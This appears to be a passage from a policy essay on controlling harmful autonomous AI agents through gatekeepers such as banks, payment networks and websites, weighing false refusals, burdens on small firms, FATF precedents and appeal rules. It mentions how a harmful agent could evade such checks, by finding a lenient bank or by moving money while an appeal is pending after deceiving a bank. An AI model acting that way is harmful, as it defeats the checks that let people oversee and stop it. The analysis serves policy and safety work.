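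An agent that has obtained a server still lacks a factory, a bank and the trust of many people. As its plans become more ambitious, it has to keep dealing with strict gatekeepers, and each deal is another chance for somebody to notice it. Whether the server is enough depends on what the agent wants to do and how soon. Refusals therefore do little to prevent a harm that takes one cheap purchase, but they are a much better defence against a plan that takes years of growing spending.

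### The price of closing the last gaps

Fuller coverage gets harder to achieve as more gatekeepers join, because the remaining holdouts gain customers, as in the model of the last tax haven, and need a larger payment or threat to give in. Stricter checks also turn away more people who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose a million agents apply for bank accounts and 1,000 of them are harmful. A check that catches 95% of harmful agents and wrongly refuses 2% of lawful ones stops 950 harmful agents and turns away about 20,000 lawful ones. A stricter check that catches 99% but wrongly refuses 10% stops 990 harmful agents and turns away about 100,000 lawful ones. Stopping 40 more harmful agents therefore means wrongly refusing about 80,000 more lawful ones, or about 2,000 for each. Those 40 may find a lenient bank elsewhere, in which case the additional refusals achieve very little.

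The burden would probably fall on the people and small firms that are least profitable to check, as it did when correspondent banks withdrew from small and risky countries. A shopkeeper who relies on an agent to handle orders in a foreign language might lose that help, while a large company could afford to have its agents certified. If websites had to block every unregistered agent, people without standard identity documents could have trouble proving they were human.

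FATF has had to deal with similar side effects. It has issued new guidance on financial inclusion (Financial Institutions News, 2026), and in June 2026 it changed a recommendation to protect humanitarian aid from the effects of sanctions (Sanction Scanner). Both changes came long after banks had begun turning away customers they considered too risky or too expensive to check.

Concentrated control also carries a political risk. Nearly complete coverage is realistic only in layers with very few firms, so a rule that works well there gives those firms power they can misuse, as the WikiLeaks blockade showed. Firms may also be tempted to restrict agents for commercial reasons. A large bank that fears losing cheap deposits could describe a ban on rival companies' agents as a safety measure, and a payment network could refuse identifiers issued by its competitors.

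Governments could limit this by publishing the grounds for refusal, requiring networks to accept any certifier that meets a public standard, and letting refused customers appeal to someone outside the firm. But an agent that has deceived a bank could move its money while its appeal is pending. A regulator could let the bank freeze large transfers immediately but require it to keep small, ordinary payments going until the appeal is heard. A lawful business could then still make payroll after a false alarm, but a harmful agent would also have enough money to pay for a server.
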